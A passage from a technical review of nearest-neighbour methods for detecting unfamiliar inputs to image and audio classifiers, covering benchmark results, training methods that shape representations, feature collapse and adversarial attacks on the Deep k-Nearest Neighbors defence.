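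Using the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, rather than the first, prevents a single odd training example from making an unfamiliar input look familiar. An input is treated as familiar only if at least k stored vectors are close to it. Sun and colleagues also tried the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, which Kuan and Mueller use, and it performed about equally well.

### Why unit length matters

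Familiar images tend to have longer representation vectors than unfamiliar ones. This fits Pearce and colleagues' explanation of softmax confidence, in which unfamiliar images produce weaker activations because they lack the features the network has learned to detect. But it makes plain Euclidean distance a less reliable measure of unfamiliarity, because two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in almost the same direction.

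If a familiar image's representation and a stored vector both have length 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, the distance between them is 4.47. If an unfamiliar image's representation has length 2 and a stored vector has length 4, with a cosine similarity of only 0.2, the distance is √(4 + 16 − 3.2), or 4.10. The unfamiliar image therefore appears closer to the training data than the familiar one.

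On ImageNet, using a network with contrastive training (explained in the next section), Sun and colleagues found that scaling to unit length reduced the FPR95 by 61 percentage points, from about 99% to 38%. A random score would wrongly accept 95% of unfamiliar images, so the unscaled distance was worse than guessing at this threshold.

Scaling removes the length of a representation, which is a useful clue if unfamiliar images tend to have short representations. Scores based on the raw class scores retain this clue, which may be one reason some of them compete well with distances.

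### What the theory proves

Sun and colleagues support the method with a theorem that connects the distance to probability. If the representation has m numbers, the unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions. Around the new input, imagine the smallest patch of that surface that contains k stored vectors. Its radius is r_k, and its area is roughly c_b · r_k^(m−1), where c_b is a constant. The patch contains k of the n stored vectors, so an estimate of the density of familiar data at that point is

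p̂_in = k / (n · c_b · r_k^(m−1))

The larger the distance, the lower the estimated density. Suppose also that a share ε of all inputs is unfamiliar and that these have density p_out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at z is familiar is

P(familiar | z) = (1 − ε) p_in / [(1 − ε) p_in + ε p_out]

Nobody knows p_out in advance. Sun and colleagues assume that it is zero where familiar data are dense and equal to a constant c_0 everywhere else. Under this assumption, the estimated probability is at least β exactly when

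r_k ≤ [ (1 − β)(1 − ε) k / (β ε c_b n c_0) ]^(1/(m−1))

So thresholding the distance gives the same decisions as a Bayes classifier that uses the estimated densities. This is a good reason to prefer distance to a count of labels, which has no such link to density.

The theorem is weaker than it may appear because it depends mostly on an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. If they are equally common everywhere outside the dense regions, only low density distinguishes them, and any score that ranks inputs by density will be right. Real unfamiliar images are not spread evenly. Pearce and colleagues found that networks give some of them much the same representations as training images, and the assumption sets p_out to zero there. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption the failure that matters most in practice.

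The density estimate is also poor at realistic sizes. Sun and colleagues cite a result that it approaches the true density as k grows and k/n shrinks. But the bound on its error includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which is 0.987 for CIFAR-10 with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512. Reducing this term to 0.5 would take more than 10^150 stored examples, even with k = 1. The estimate would improve faster if the representations lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, as they may, but the theorem doesn't assume or show this, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

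### Results on networks with ordinary training

Sun and colleagues first compared scores on a ResNet-18 network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over five sources of unfamiliar images:

| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.67 | 90.86 |
| Energy | 38.02 | 93.05 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.94 | 86.50 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 29.15 | 94.55 |

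The classifier's accuracy is 94.21% in every row because all four scores use the same network and don't change its predictions. Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores. Mahalanobis distance fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and measures how far the input is from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread. Sun and colleagues tested the representations of each class and found that they don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of a class.

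The neighbour distance had the best average FPR95, but it wasn't the best on any of the five sources. Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers, at 9.24% compared with 27.97%, but much worse on photographs of places, at 83.50% compared with 47.84%. The neighbour distance didn't fail badly on any source, which is valuable because a detector's user doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will turn up.

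The ImageNet results are less impressive. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, using the neighbour distance instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 66.95% to 54.68% and raised the average AUROC from 81.99% to 84.37%. The average reduction in FPR95 came from one source, a collection of textures, on which it fell from 68.00% to 10.90%. On the other three sources, one of plants and two of scenes, the neighbour distance was no improvement on average, with an FPR95 of 68.9% compared with 66.6% for softmax confidence.

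The type of network makes a large difference. With ViT-B/16, a transformer that also had ordinary training on ImageNet labels, the neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 7.30% on plants, compared with 59.77% for the ResNet-50. On textures, however, the transformer did worse than the ResNet-50, at 39.91%.

### Clearly different and closely similar images

Researchers now mostly compare detectors on OpenOOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near inputs, since both contain pictures of individual objects. The far inputs are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The team removed images that overlap with the training classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet.

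For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found it hard to say which new classes count as similar. They therefore divided the sources by how difficult detectors found them. The near sources are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand. Low scores on near ImageNet inputs are thus partly a matter of definition, but the differences between methods are still informative. These are AUROC values for networks with ordinary training:

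| Training data | Near: softmax / neighbour distance (%) | Far: softmax / neighbour distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.64 | 90.73 / 92.96 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 81.57 | 90.13 / 93.16 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 / 71.10 | 85.23 / 90.18 |

Neighbour distance does better than softmax confidence on far inputs for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (82.40% against 77.76%) and both versions of ImageNet. On near inputs, it does better for CIFAR-10 but worse for both versions of ImageNet. On ImageNet-1K, it ranks 7th of 19 methods for far inputs and 15th for near ones.

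This is probably because ImageNet's classes are more closely packed. A dog of a breed outside those classes will have a representation among those of the included breeds, so its k-th neighbour will be close. The softmax may still split its probability between two or three similar breeds, and the resulting drop in confidence is then a better sign than distance that the input is unfamiliar.

*COMBOOD* (2026) describes the neighbour distance as the best method in OpenOOD's comparison for networks that are already trained, on both near and far inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it ranks first on near inputs for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet results don't support the claim. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins everywhere, and that the neighbour distance, for example, does very well on small datasets but has no clear advantage on large ones. *COMBOOD* proposes a combined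 method that beats the neighbour distance in most of the paper's tests, on both near and far inputs.

Two further comparisons from 2026 use newer networks on ImageNet-1K. The results for one network in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) give these average AUROC values for the near and far sources:

| Score | Near (%) | Far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 81.4 | 93.8 |
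| GEN | 84.7 | 93.8 |
| ViM | 83.4 | 94.9 |

GEN is a kind of entropy that uses only the softmax probabilities. ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how far the representation departs from the main directions of the training data. The neighbour distance again helps mostly on far inputs, but GEN matches it there and beats it on near inputs, without storing any training examples. Much of softmax confidence's weakness therefore seems to come from ignoring all but the largest probability, since the smaller ones are also informative. This result is a clear exception to Kuan and Mueller's 2022 conclusion that methods based only on a network's predictions are reliably worse than those that use its representations.

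*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a small Swin Transformer and reports error rates at a 95% threshold. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as the positives in OpenOOD, so this rate is the share of familiar images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, and lower is still better. The average error was 49.2% on far inputs and 71.1% on near inputs for softmax confidence, 37.1% and 73.4% for the neighbour distance, and 32.6% and 63.6% for GEN. The paper's own method, VNS, had the lowest error on near inputs, at 56.0%, and the lowest average over all five sources. On far inputs its error was 28.0%, slightly above the 27.5% of RMDS++, a method based on Mahalanobis distance.

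The same test shows why a detector shouldn't be chosen by its rank on one network. ASH, which sets most of an input's activations to zero before scoring it, was the best method on ImageNet-1K with Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, at 95.74% AUROC on far inputs. With the Swin Transformer, its AUROC averaged 45.37%, which is worse than guessing. Neighbour distance is no longer among the best methods for ImageNet, but on average it still beat softmax confidence with every network in the test.

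### Sound recordings and driving scenes

Researchers developed and tuned most of these scores on photographs, so testing them on sound is a useful check. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied Sun and colleagues' method to two audio classifiers. One recognises six kinds of human sound, such as coughs and sneezes, and the other recognises 31 spoken English keywords. They tested each on seven other collections of recordings.

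For the classifier of human sounds, the average FPR95 fell from 64.43% with softmax confidence to 43.94% with the neighbour distance. For the keyword classifier, it fell from 45.11% to 17.0%. As with photographs, inputs similar to the training data were much harder to detect. The keyword classifier's FPR95 with the neighbour distance was only 2.63% on emotional speech, but 39.37% on Spanish keywords and 52.29% on another collection of spoken commands. Unlike on ImageNet, the distance still did better than softmax confidence on these similar inputs, for which softmax confidence had FPR95s of 67.33% and 73.01%.

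The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of score. When Bukhsh and Saeed replaced their MobileNet with an EfficientNet for human sounds, softmax confidence alone improved from 64.43% to 35.93%, which was better than the neighbour distance with the MobileNet. The neighbour distance also improved, to 16.71%. ODIN, an older method that adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly modifies the input, had almost the same result, 16.77%.

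Driving scenes are harder because the detector has to find an unknown object in an otherwise familiar picture. A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to each pixel, so every location needs its own score. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) compared each location's representation with 100,000 stored representations from the training images and averaged the distances to the three nearest. As with whole images, the scoring does not change the network's output.

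They compared this distance with energy, which uses only the class scores. The table gives the average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pixels that really belong to unknown objects, averaged over many thresholds:

| Network | RoadAnomaly: class scores / distance (%) | StreetHazards: class scores / distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 28.58 / 27.81 | 23.87 / 15.30 |
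| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.04 / 40.89 | 15.79 / 20.30 |
| MiT-B2 (transformer) | 69.62 / 72.59 | 16.11 / 37.33 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 56.39 / 79.47 | 18.16 / 45.69 |

The distance was worse than the class scores on both datasets with the ResNet, but far better with the ViT. Galesso and colleagues relate this to a general problem in high-dimensional spaces, where the nearest and furthest points tend to be almost equally far away. One reason they give for the ViT's better distances is that transformers divide their attention layers into several "heads", each of which works with a shorter vector. A similar division improved the results of convolutional networks too.

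Vectors from inside the transformer's attention layers worked about 20% better than the layers' final outputs for ViT, and about 55% better for MiT. Detection tended to peak before the network had finished learning to segment. Galesso and colleagues still used the fully trained networks, which are the versions a developer would choose for segmentation.

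## How training shapes the neighbourhoods

The driving tests suggest that training a network to predict labels more accurately can make the distances between its representations less useful. If a layer represents two inputs identically, they get the same neighbour score whatever the choice of k or distance measure. Several methods therefore change how the network is trained.

### Pulling each class together

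Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label. It needs the classes to be separable by a linear layer, but the examples of one class can still be widely scattered. Supervised contrastive training, which Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020, acts directly on the similarities between examples. For each image i in a batch, the loss is

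L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{p ∈ P_i} log [ exp(⟨z_i, z_p⟩/τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(⟨z_i, z_a⟩/τ) ]

Here z_i is a unit-length vector that the network computes for image i, P_i contains the other images in the batch with the same label, and τ is a temperature. The sum in the denominator covers every other image in the batch. Because the vectors have length one, ⟨z_i, z_p⟩ is their cosine similarity. The loss falls when an image becomes more similar to its own class or less similar to the other classes.

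Suppose τ is 0.1 and a batch contains a cat, a second cat with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the first, and a dog. If the dog's similarity to the first cat is 0.8, the fraction is 0.73 and the first cat's loss is 0.31. If training lowers this similarity to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

Sun and colleagues measured the k-th neighbour distance on CIFAR-10 networks with both types of training:

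| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training: FPR95 (%) | Contrastive training: FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 27.97 | 2.42 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.50 | 1.78 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 24.68 | 20.06 |
| Textures | 26.74 | 8.09 |
| Places | 47.84 | 23.02 |
| Average | 29.15 | 11.07 |

Accuracy also rose, from 94.21% to 95.07%. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. With Mahalanobis distance, the average FPR95 fell by a similar amount, from 37.94% to 16.52%. The type of training therefore made a larger difference than the choice between Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance.

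On ImageNet, contrastive training lowered the average FPR95 of the neighbour distance from 54.68% to 38.47%. It helped with plants and scenes, but the FPR95 on textures rose from 10.90% to 15.55%.

Unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes remain hard to detect. When the contrastive CIFAR-10 network received images from CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 38.83%, more than three times the average in the table. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, for instance, and a network that has learned to place images of trucks close together may well place these near them too.

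Sun and colleagues apply the loss to a vector of 128 numbers, which a few extra layers compute from the last hidden layer, but they search for neighbours in the last hidden layer itself. On ImageNet, they found that this worked better than searching the 128-number vectors for every source of unfamiliar images. They think this is probably because the shorter vector preserves less information.

### Mixing classes in the hidden layers

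Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, trained networks to do nearly the opposite. Their loss measures how well a layer separates the classes in a batch of b examples:

L_sn = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j ≠ i, y_j = y_i} exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_{k ≠ i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/T) ]

Here x_i is the layer's representation of example i, y_i is its label and T is a temperature. If we choose a neighbour for example i at random, with closer examples more likely to be chosen, the fraction is the probability that the neighbour has the same label as i. The loss is lower when the layer separates the classes better.

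For unit-length vectors, the exponentials in the soft nearest neighbour loss match those in the contrastive loss if T = 2τ, apart from a constant factor that cancels. But the two losses treat a scattered class differently. Suppose a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a second cat, and of 0 to both a third cat and a dog. With τ = 0.1, its soft nearest neighbour loss is about 0.0001, because one close cat is enough to make the loss small. Its contrastive loss is 4.5, because it averages over both other cats. Minimising the soft nearest neighbour loss can therefore leave a class in several separate clusters, while contrastive training pushes the whole class towards a single cluster.

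Frosst and colleagues compute this loss for every hidden layer, multiply it by a negative number α, and add it to the cross-entropy. Training then increases the mixing of classes in the hidden layers, while the cross-entropy still makes the final class scores separate them.

They argue that if a network packs each class into its own cluster, it may behave inconsistently on inputs outside the clusters. Mixing the classes encourages the network to group examples by features that several classes share. An unfamiliar input without those features should lie apart from the training data and have unusually few neighbours from the predicted class. Papernot and Frosst suggest that mixing also makes the classes overlap more in ambiguous regions. That would help DkNN in particular, because it detects uncertainty only through disagreement among the neighbours' labels.

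Mixing slightly improved average accuracy, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on pictures of clothing, and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. Frosst and colleagues also ran an automated search on CIFAR-10 that allowed either sign for α, and it selected large negative values, which mean strong mixing.

The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is weaker. Frosst and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the class scores of a house-number network in two dimensions. CIFAR-10 photographs appeared close to the house numbers with ordinary training, but formed a separate cluster with mixing. t-SNE can distort the gaps between clusters, so the plot doesn't show how many photographs a detector would catch. On adversarial examples, credibility followed accuracy more closely in the mixed networks. Mixing the classes with the triplet loss instead brought no such improvement on MNIST.

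These results are compatible with the benefit of compact classes, partly because they concern different layers and different scores. Frosst and colleagues found that mixing helps the layers that extract features but not the last hidden layer, which Sun and colleagues search. DkNN can benefit from mixing because it counts labels, whereas a distance score ignores labels and needs familiar inputs to lie close together. The case for compact classes is better supported because it rests on measured detection rates.

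Separating the classes also seems to make lookup more accurate. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, tried both signs of α on MNIST and reported the version that separates the classes. A neighbour search in that network's third convolutional layer was 99.40% accurate, compared with 98.70% for an ordinary network. It was the most accurate of the networks they compared, but also the easiest to fool with small alterations.

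### Replacing softmax during training

DkNN looks up neighbours in a network that was trained to use softmax. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, train the network to predict by lookup from the start. It maps each input to a short vector h, and the probability of class k is

P(y = k | x) = Σ_{i: y_i = k} w(h, h_i) / Σ_i w(h, h_i)

w(h, h_i) = exp(−‖h − h_i‖²)

Every training example counts towards the predicted label, but its weight falls quickly with distance, from 1 at distance 0 to 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. The nearest few therefore usually determine the label. The ten nearest examples gave the same label as the sum over all examples for 98% of CIFAR-10 test images, but for only 77% of cases on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data.

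Comparing each example with the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so Card and colleagues predict its label from the other examples in its batch. They minimise the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is the same as minimising the soft nearest neighbour loss in the last layer with T = 1. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer than with softmax. The stored vectors can be small, since h needs only about as many numbers as there are classes. For CIFAR-10, 45,000 vectors of ten numbers take up less than 2 MB.

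Card and colleagues compared weighted averaging with softmax on nine datasets of tables, images and text. Weighted averaging was less accurate on all nine. The difference was at most 0.3 percentage points on eight of the datasets, but on Covertype, weighted averaging reached 76.0% and softmax 77.4%. They measured calibration by the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual accuracy. This gap ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points for weighted averaging and from 0.5 to 2.9 for softmax. Weighted averaging was better calibrated on four datasets and worse on five.

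The probabilities can still be high for unfamiliar inputs, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the weights. Suppose an input's squared distance is 20 from the only cat in the training set and 25 from the only dog. The weights are e^−20 and e^−25, so the probability of "cat" is 0.993, although both animals are very far away. For conformal prediction, Card and colleagues therefore use a nonconformity score that leaves out the division:

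η(x, k) = −Σ_{i: y_i = k} w(h, h_i)

In the example, the total weight for "cat" is about two billionths. If the calibration examples have close neighbours, both labels get a p-value of zero, so the credibility is zero too.

Card and colleagues tested this by training on six of the seven forest types in Covertype and testing on the seventh. Average credibility for the seventh type was 0.2 with weighted averaging and 0.9 with a softmax network using its probabilities as the conformity score. Without ties, ordinary inputs would average at least about 0.5, so the softmax network scored the unknown forest type as more typical than ordinary inputs. Weighted averaging had a smaller advantage on images. When a clothing classifier received handwritten digits, both methods gave most of them low credibility, though weighted averaging gave lower values. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on another collection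 of small photographs, the two methods gave similar credibility scores.

### Making neighbours' predictions agree

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, keep the softmax for predictions and use neighbours only during training. Their method, NeSCal, has three stages:

1. Train the network with cross-entropy until its representations are reasonably developed.
2. Find each training example's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance, and keep these lists fixed.
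3. Continue training with an added penalty for differences between neighbours' softmax probabilities, and gradually reduce the penalty.

The loss in the third stage is

L = L_CE + λ · average of JS(p_i, p_j) over all neighbouring pairs

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no class in common.

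Horowitz and Gal prove a condition for when averaging two neighbours' confidences reduces their calibration error. Suppose two neighbouring predictions each have an 80% chance of being right, but their softmax confidences are 0.9 and 0.7. Averaging gives both the correct confidence of 0.8. If both confidences are 0.9, averaging changes nothing, because the neighbours have the same error. Temperature scaling can reduce this shared overconfidence, so it complements averaging. If the neighbours' true chances of being right are very different, forcing their confidences to agree can make calibration worse.

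The main measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy on test data, so lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | NeSCal | Ordinary, with temperature scaling | NeSCal, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.803 | 0.849 | 0.794 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.470 | 1.413 | 1.442 | 1.410 |
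| Covertype | 0.252 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.729 |

NeSCal improved on ordinary training in all 11 settings tested. Before temperature scaling, the gains were 3.9% to 11.7% on images but only 0.4% to 1.3% on tables and text, and a form of label smoothing did much better on 20 Newsgroups, at 0.631. After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest value of the eight training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings.

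The choice of neighbours matters, since random links between examples gave worse results in all three tests that used them. The method adds less than 1% to training time on the CIFAR datasets and nothing to prediction time. But the penalty only compares training examples with one another, so it doesn't directly lower the network's confidence far from the training data.

### When unfamiliar inputs land on familiar ones

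Training can also remove information that a neighbour score depends on. A classifier trained only on white digits can ignore colour, and a red 7 may then have the same representation as a white one. Mukhoti and colleagues describe the general problem, feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to regions occupied by familiar ones. Accuracy on familiar data doesn't reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a toy example of networks that perform equally well, although one has collapsed features.

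One remedy is to make the network preserve distances between inputs, at least roughly. For a network f, this means requiring that

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

for any two inputs x and x′, where K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same representation, and the upper limit prevents a small change in the input from causing a very large change in the representation.

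Residual networks can meet this requirement because each block adds its input x to a learned function g(x), so its output is x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, and c is less than 1, then two inputs can't get closer together than 1 − c times their original distance. However, *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains that researchers usually allow c to exceed 1 because this works better in practice, which voids the guarantee. The paper proves a weaker result, that under fairly mild conditions residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs.

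*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Also training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Even a network that preserved distances perfectly would only preserve the distances between images' pixel values, which are a poor guide to what the images show. These constraints can therefore stop inputs from merging, but they don't ensure that an unfamiliar input's neighbours are far away.

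Making classes more compact can contribute to collapse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each example and the centre of its class. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 94.83% to 93.66%. This suggests that tighter classes are not always better for detection, although the difference is small and the detector used Mahalanobis distance instead of neighbours. The detector was also trained on some images of house numbers, which were one of the three test sources.

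The risk is greater when all the training images are of one kind, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that features shared by every class, such as the general look of a tissue slide, don't help to tell the classes apart, so training does little to preserve them. But these features would distinguish a tissue slide from a photograph of a street. In a simple linear model that represents an input x as Ax, training keeps only the directions in A that separate the classes. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one by δ, and δ lies outside those directions, then Aδ is approximately zero and the two inputs have almost the same representation.

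Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight such datasets. On six of them, the representations had 2,048 numbers but varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. The researchers then tested the neighbour distance on images of other kinds and on new classes of the same kind. Their FPR95, like OpenOOD's, is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged:

| Training | Other kinds of image: FPR95 (%) | New classes of the same kind: FPR95 (%) |
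|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.98 | 70.28 |
| Supervised contrastive | 44.39 | 64.68 |
| Teacher-guided | 22.71 | 68.39 |

Contrastive training made it harder to detect other kinds of image. Sun and colleagues found the opposite, probably because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain very varied classes, so a network needs many different features to separate them. On a narrow dataset, pulling the images of each class together can remove the few remaining features that would reveal other kinds of image.

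The collapse is incomplete even with ordinary training. Unfamiliar images usually still differed more than familiar ones in the directions that don't separate the classes, but a plain distance gives these small differences little weight. Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which account for them better, had FPR95s of 25.55% and 26.43% on other kinds of image, compared with 34.98% for the neighbour distance.

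Yang and colleagues' remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen copy of DINOv2, a network trained on many kinds of image. For each training image, they take DINOv2's representation and remove the directions that separate the classes. The new network learns to predict what remains while it learns to classify. After training, the new network no longer needs DINOv2. Accuracy improved slightly on average but fell by 4.1 points on a dataset of yoga poses.

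Fine-tuning a good general model can also cause collapse. With Mahalanobis distance, the frozen DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 1.09% on other kinds of image, which rose to 22.30% after ordinary fine-tuning on the narrow datasets. But on new classes of the same kind of image, the frozen model did worse, with an FPR95 of 81.21% compared with 68.30% after fine-tuning. An operator with enough computing power could run both, using the frozen model to catch other kinds of image and the fine-tuned one to classify the rest, but many images from new classes would still go undetected.

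## Deliberately altered inputs

The earlier tests used letters, clothes and street scenes that nobody had chosen to fool a detector. An attacker can search for inputs that do fool it, which makes rare failures much more serious. Suppose a detector misses one in a thousand randomly altered copies of a stop sign. It will almost always catch a sign that weather has damaged. But an attacker with a copy of the system can try 5,000 alterations and, if the misses are independent, has a 99% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who knows how the system reaches its decisions can also calculate which alterations to try. The conformal guarantee gives no protection here, because the attacker's inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

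Papernot and McDaniel intended DkNN partly as a defence against adversarial examples. They argue that each layer of an ordinary network magnifies a small alteration further, until the representation ends up in the wrong class. To fool DkNN, an attacker would have to bring the input's representation close to wrong-class training examples at every layer, including the first. The first layer responds to simple features such as edges, and no earlier layer has magnified the alteration. Changing the neighbours there should therefore require a visible alteration, perhaps one that changes what the image shows.

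However, DkNN adds up the votes from all layers, so an attacker doesn't need a majority at every layer. In the four-layer MNIST network, if all 75 neighbours from the first layer had the correct label but the other 225 shared a wrong one, DkNN would predict the wrong label. That prediction would probably have low credibility, because few ordinary digits have 75 neighbours whose labels differ from the predicted one. The argument is therefore a better reason to trust low credibility as a warning than to trust the prediction.

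### Attacks on the plain network

Papernot and McDaniel first tested DkNN with three standard attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) does this in many small steps and recalculates the directions each time.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest alteration that changes the network's prediction.

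For FGSM and BIM, they limited the change in each pixel to 0.25 for MNIST, 0.05 for house numbers and 0.1 for traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows accuracy on the altered images:

| Dataset | FGSM: softmax / DkNN (%) | BIM: softmax / DkNN (%) | Carlini-Wagner: softmax / DkNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1 / 54.9 | 0.7 / 16.8 | 0.7 / 94.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.3 / 28.6 | 4.7 / 17.9 | 4.7 / 80.5 |
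| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 12.3 / 22.3 | 6.5 / 13.6 | 3.0 / 74.5 |

DkNN was more accurate in all nine tests, but all three attacks targeted only the softmax prediction. The high accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack is especially weak evidence of robustness. With the settings used, that attack needs only to push an image just past the point where the softmax prediction changes. DkNN's prediction changes at a slightly different point, so it still classifies many of these images correctly. Papernot and McDaniel found that fewer of these images' neighbours had the network's wrong label than under the other attacks.

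BIM keeps increasing the network's error for a fixed number of steps, even after the prediction has changed. DkNN misclassified more than 80% of the resulting images on every dataset, although the attack was not adapted to DkNN. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM gives an image some real features of the wrong class, which would also explain why its images often fool other networks.

Most of DkNN's errors had low credibility. On traffic signs, credibility was below 0.5 for most altered images, while softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9 under the FGSM and BIM attacks. When credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the true label. These results are encouraging, but a cut-off of 0.5 would also reject many ordinary inputs.

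### Attacks on the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel also tested DkNN against an attacker who knows about it and has the training data. For each image, they chose a guide, the image from another class with the most similar first-layer representation. They then altered the original to make its first-layer representation as close as possible to the guide's. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with a maximum pixel change of 0.3, and on 70.0% of house numbers with a maximum of 0.1.

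The paper's examples of successful attacks are images that are either ambiguous or have turned into the digit that DkNN predicted. It concludes that the attack had to change the meaning of the images, and that a limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of a "small" alteration. The point about pixel limits is reasonable. But 70.0% is a high success rate, and the low rate on MNIST could mean that the attack was weak, because matching one guide's entire first-layer representation is much harder than getting enough neighbours with the wrong label to win the vote.

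Sitawarin and Wagner make this criticism in their 2019 study and test a stronger attack. Most attacks calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the error. This fails with a neighbour vote because a tiny change usually leaves the neighbours, and therefore the vote, unchanged. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the hard vote with a smooth approximation, optimised it to alter images of digits, and then tested those images on the real DkNN. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's weights, the training set, k and the calibration set.

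The table compares the two attacks on their MNIST version of DkNN. Credibility is averaged over the successful attacks in every row except the first.

| Attack | Limit on the alteration | Accuracy (%) | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83 | 0.66 |
| Guide image (2018) | 0.2 per pixel | 88.91 | 0.08 |
| Smooth vote (2019) | 0.2 per pixel | 17.44 | 0.10 |
| Guide image (2018) | Euclidean length of about 3.5 | 50.04 | 0.14 |
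| Smooth vote (2019) | Euclidean length of about 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The new attack reduced accuracy to zero while changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The 2018 attack had succeeded on fewer than a fifth of the digits at that limit, so its failures on the rest were not evidence that DkNN could resist an informed attacker.

The new attack usually did not need to change which digit an image showed. When the change to each pixel was limited, the attack tended to spread the alteration over the whole image without noticeably changing its meaning. Alterations limited by Euclidean length were more often meaningful, such as the removal of part of the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. In Sitawarin and Wagner's illustrated example, DkNN reads an altered 6 as a 5. Almost all the last-layer neighbours are 5s, but the first-layer neighbours are still mostly 6s.

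Rejecting every input with credibility below 0.1 stopped 72% of the altered digits at a pixel limit of 0.2 and 57% at 0.3. The same cut-off lowers accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%. These results probably overstate how well the defence works, since Sitawarin and Wagner designed the attack to keep alterations small, not to raise credibility. They expect that simple tuning of the attack could raise it.

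Papernot and McDaniel still consider credibility a more robust warning than softmax confidence. They don't report softmax confidence for the same digits, but their view is plausible, given that Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 1.00 on altered images. A credibility cut-off would be less practical for house numbers and traffic signs, because more of the ordinary images have low credibility.

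### Training on altered images

The attacks succeed because small changes to an image can move its late representations a long way. Adversarial training addresses this cause directly. At each step, it attacks the current network and then trains it to classify the altered images correctly. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ Σ_(x, y) max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

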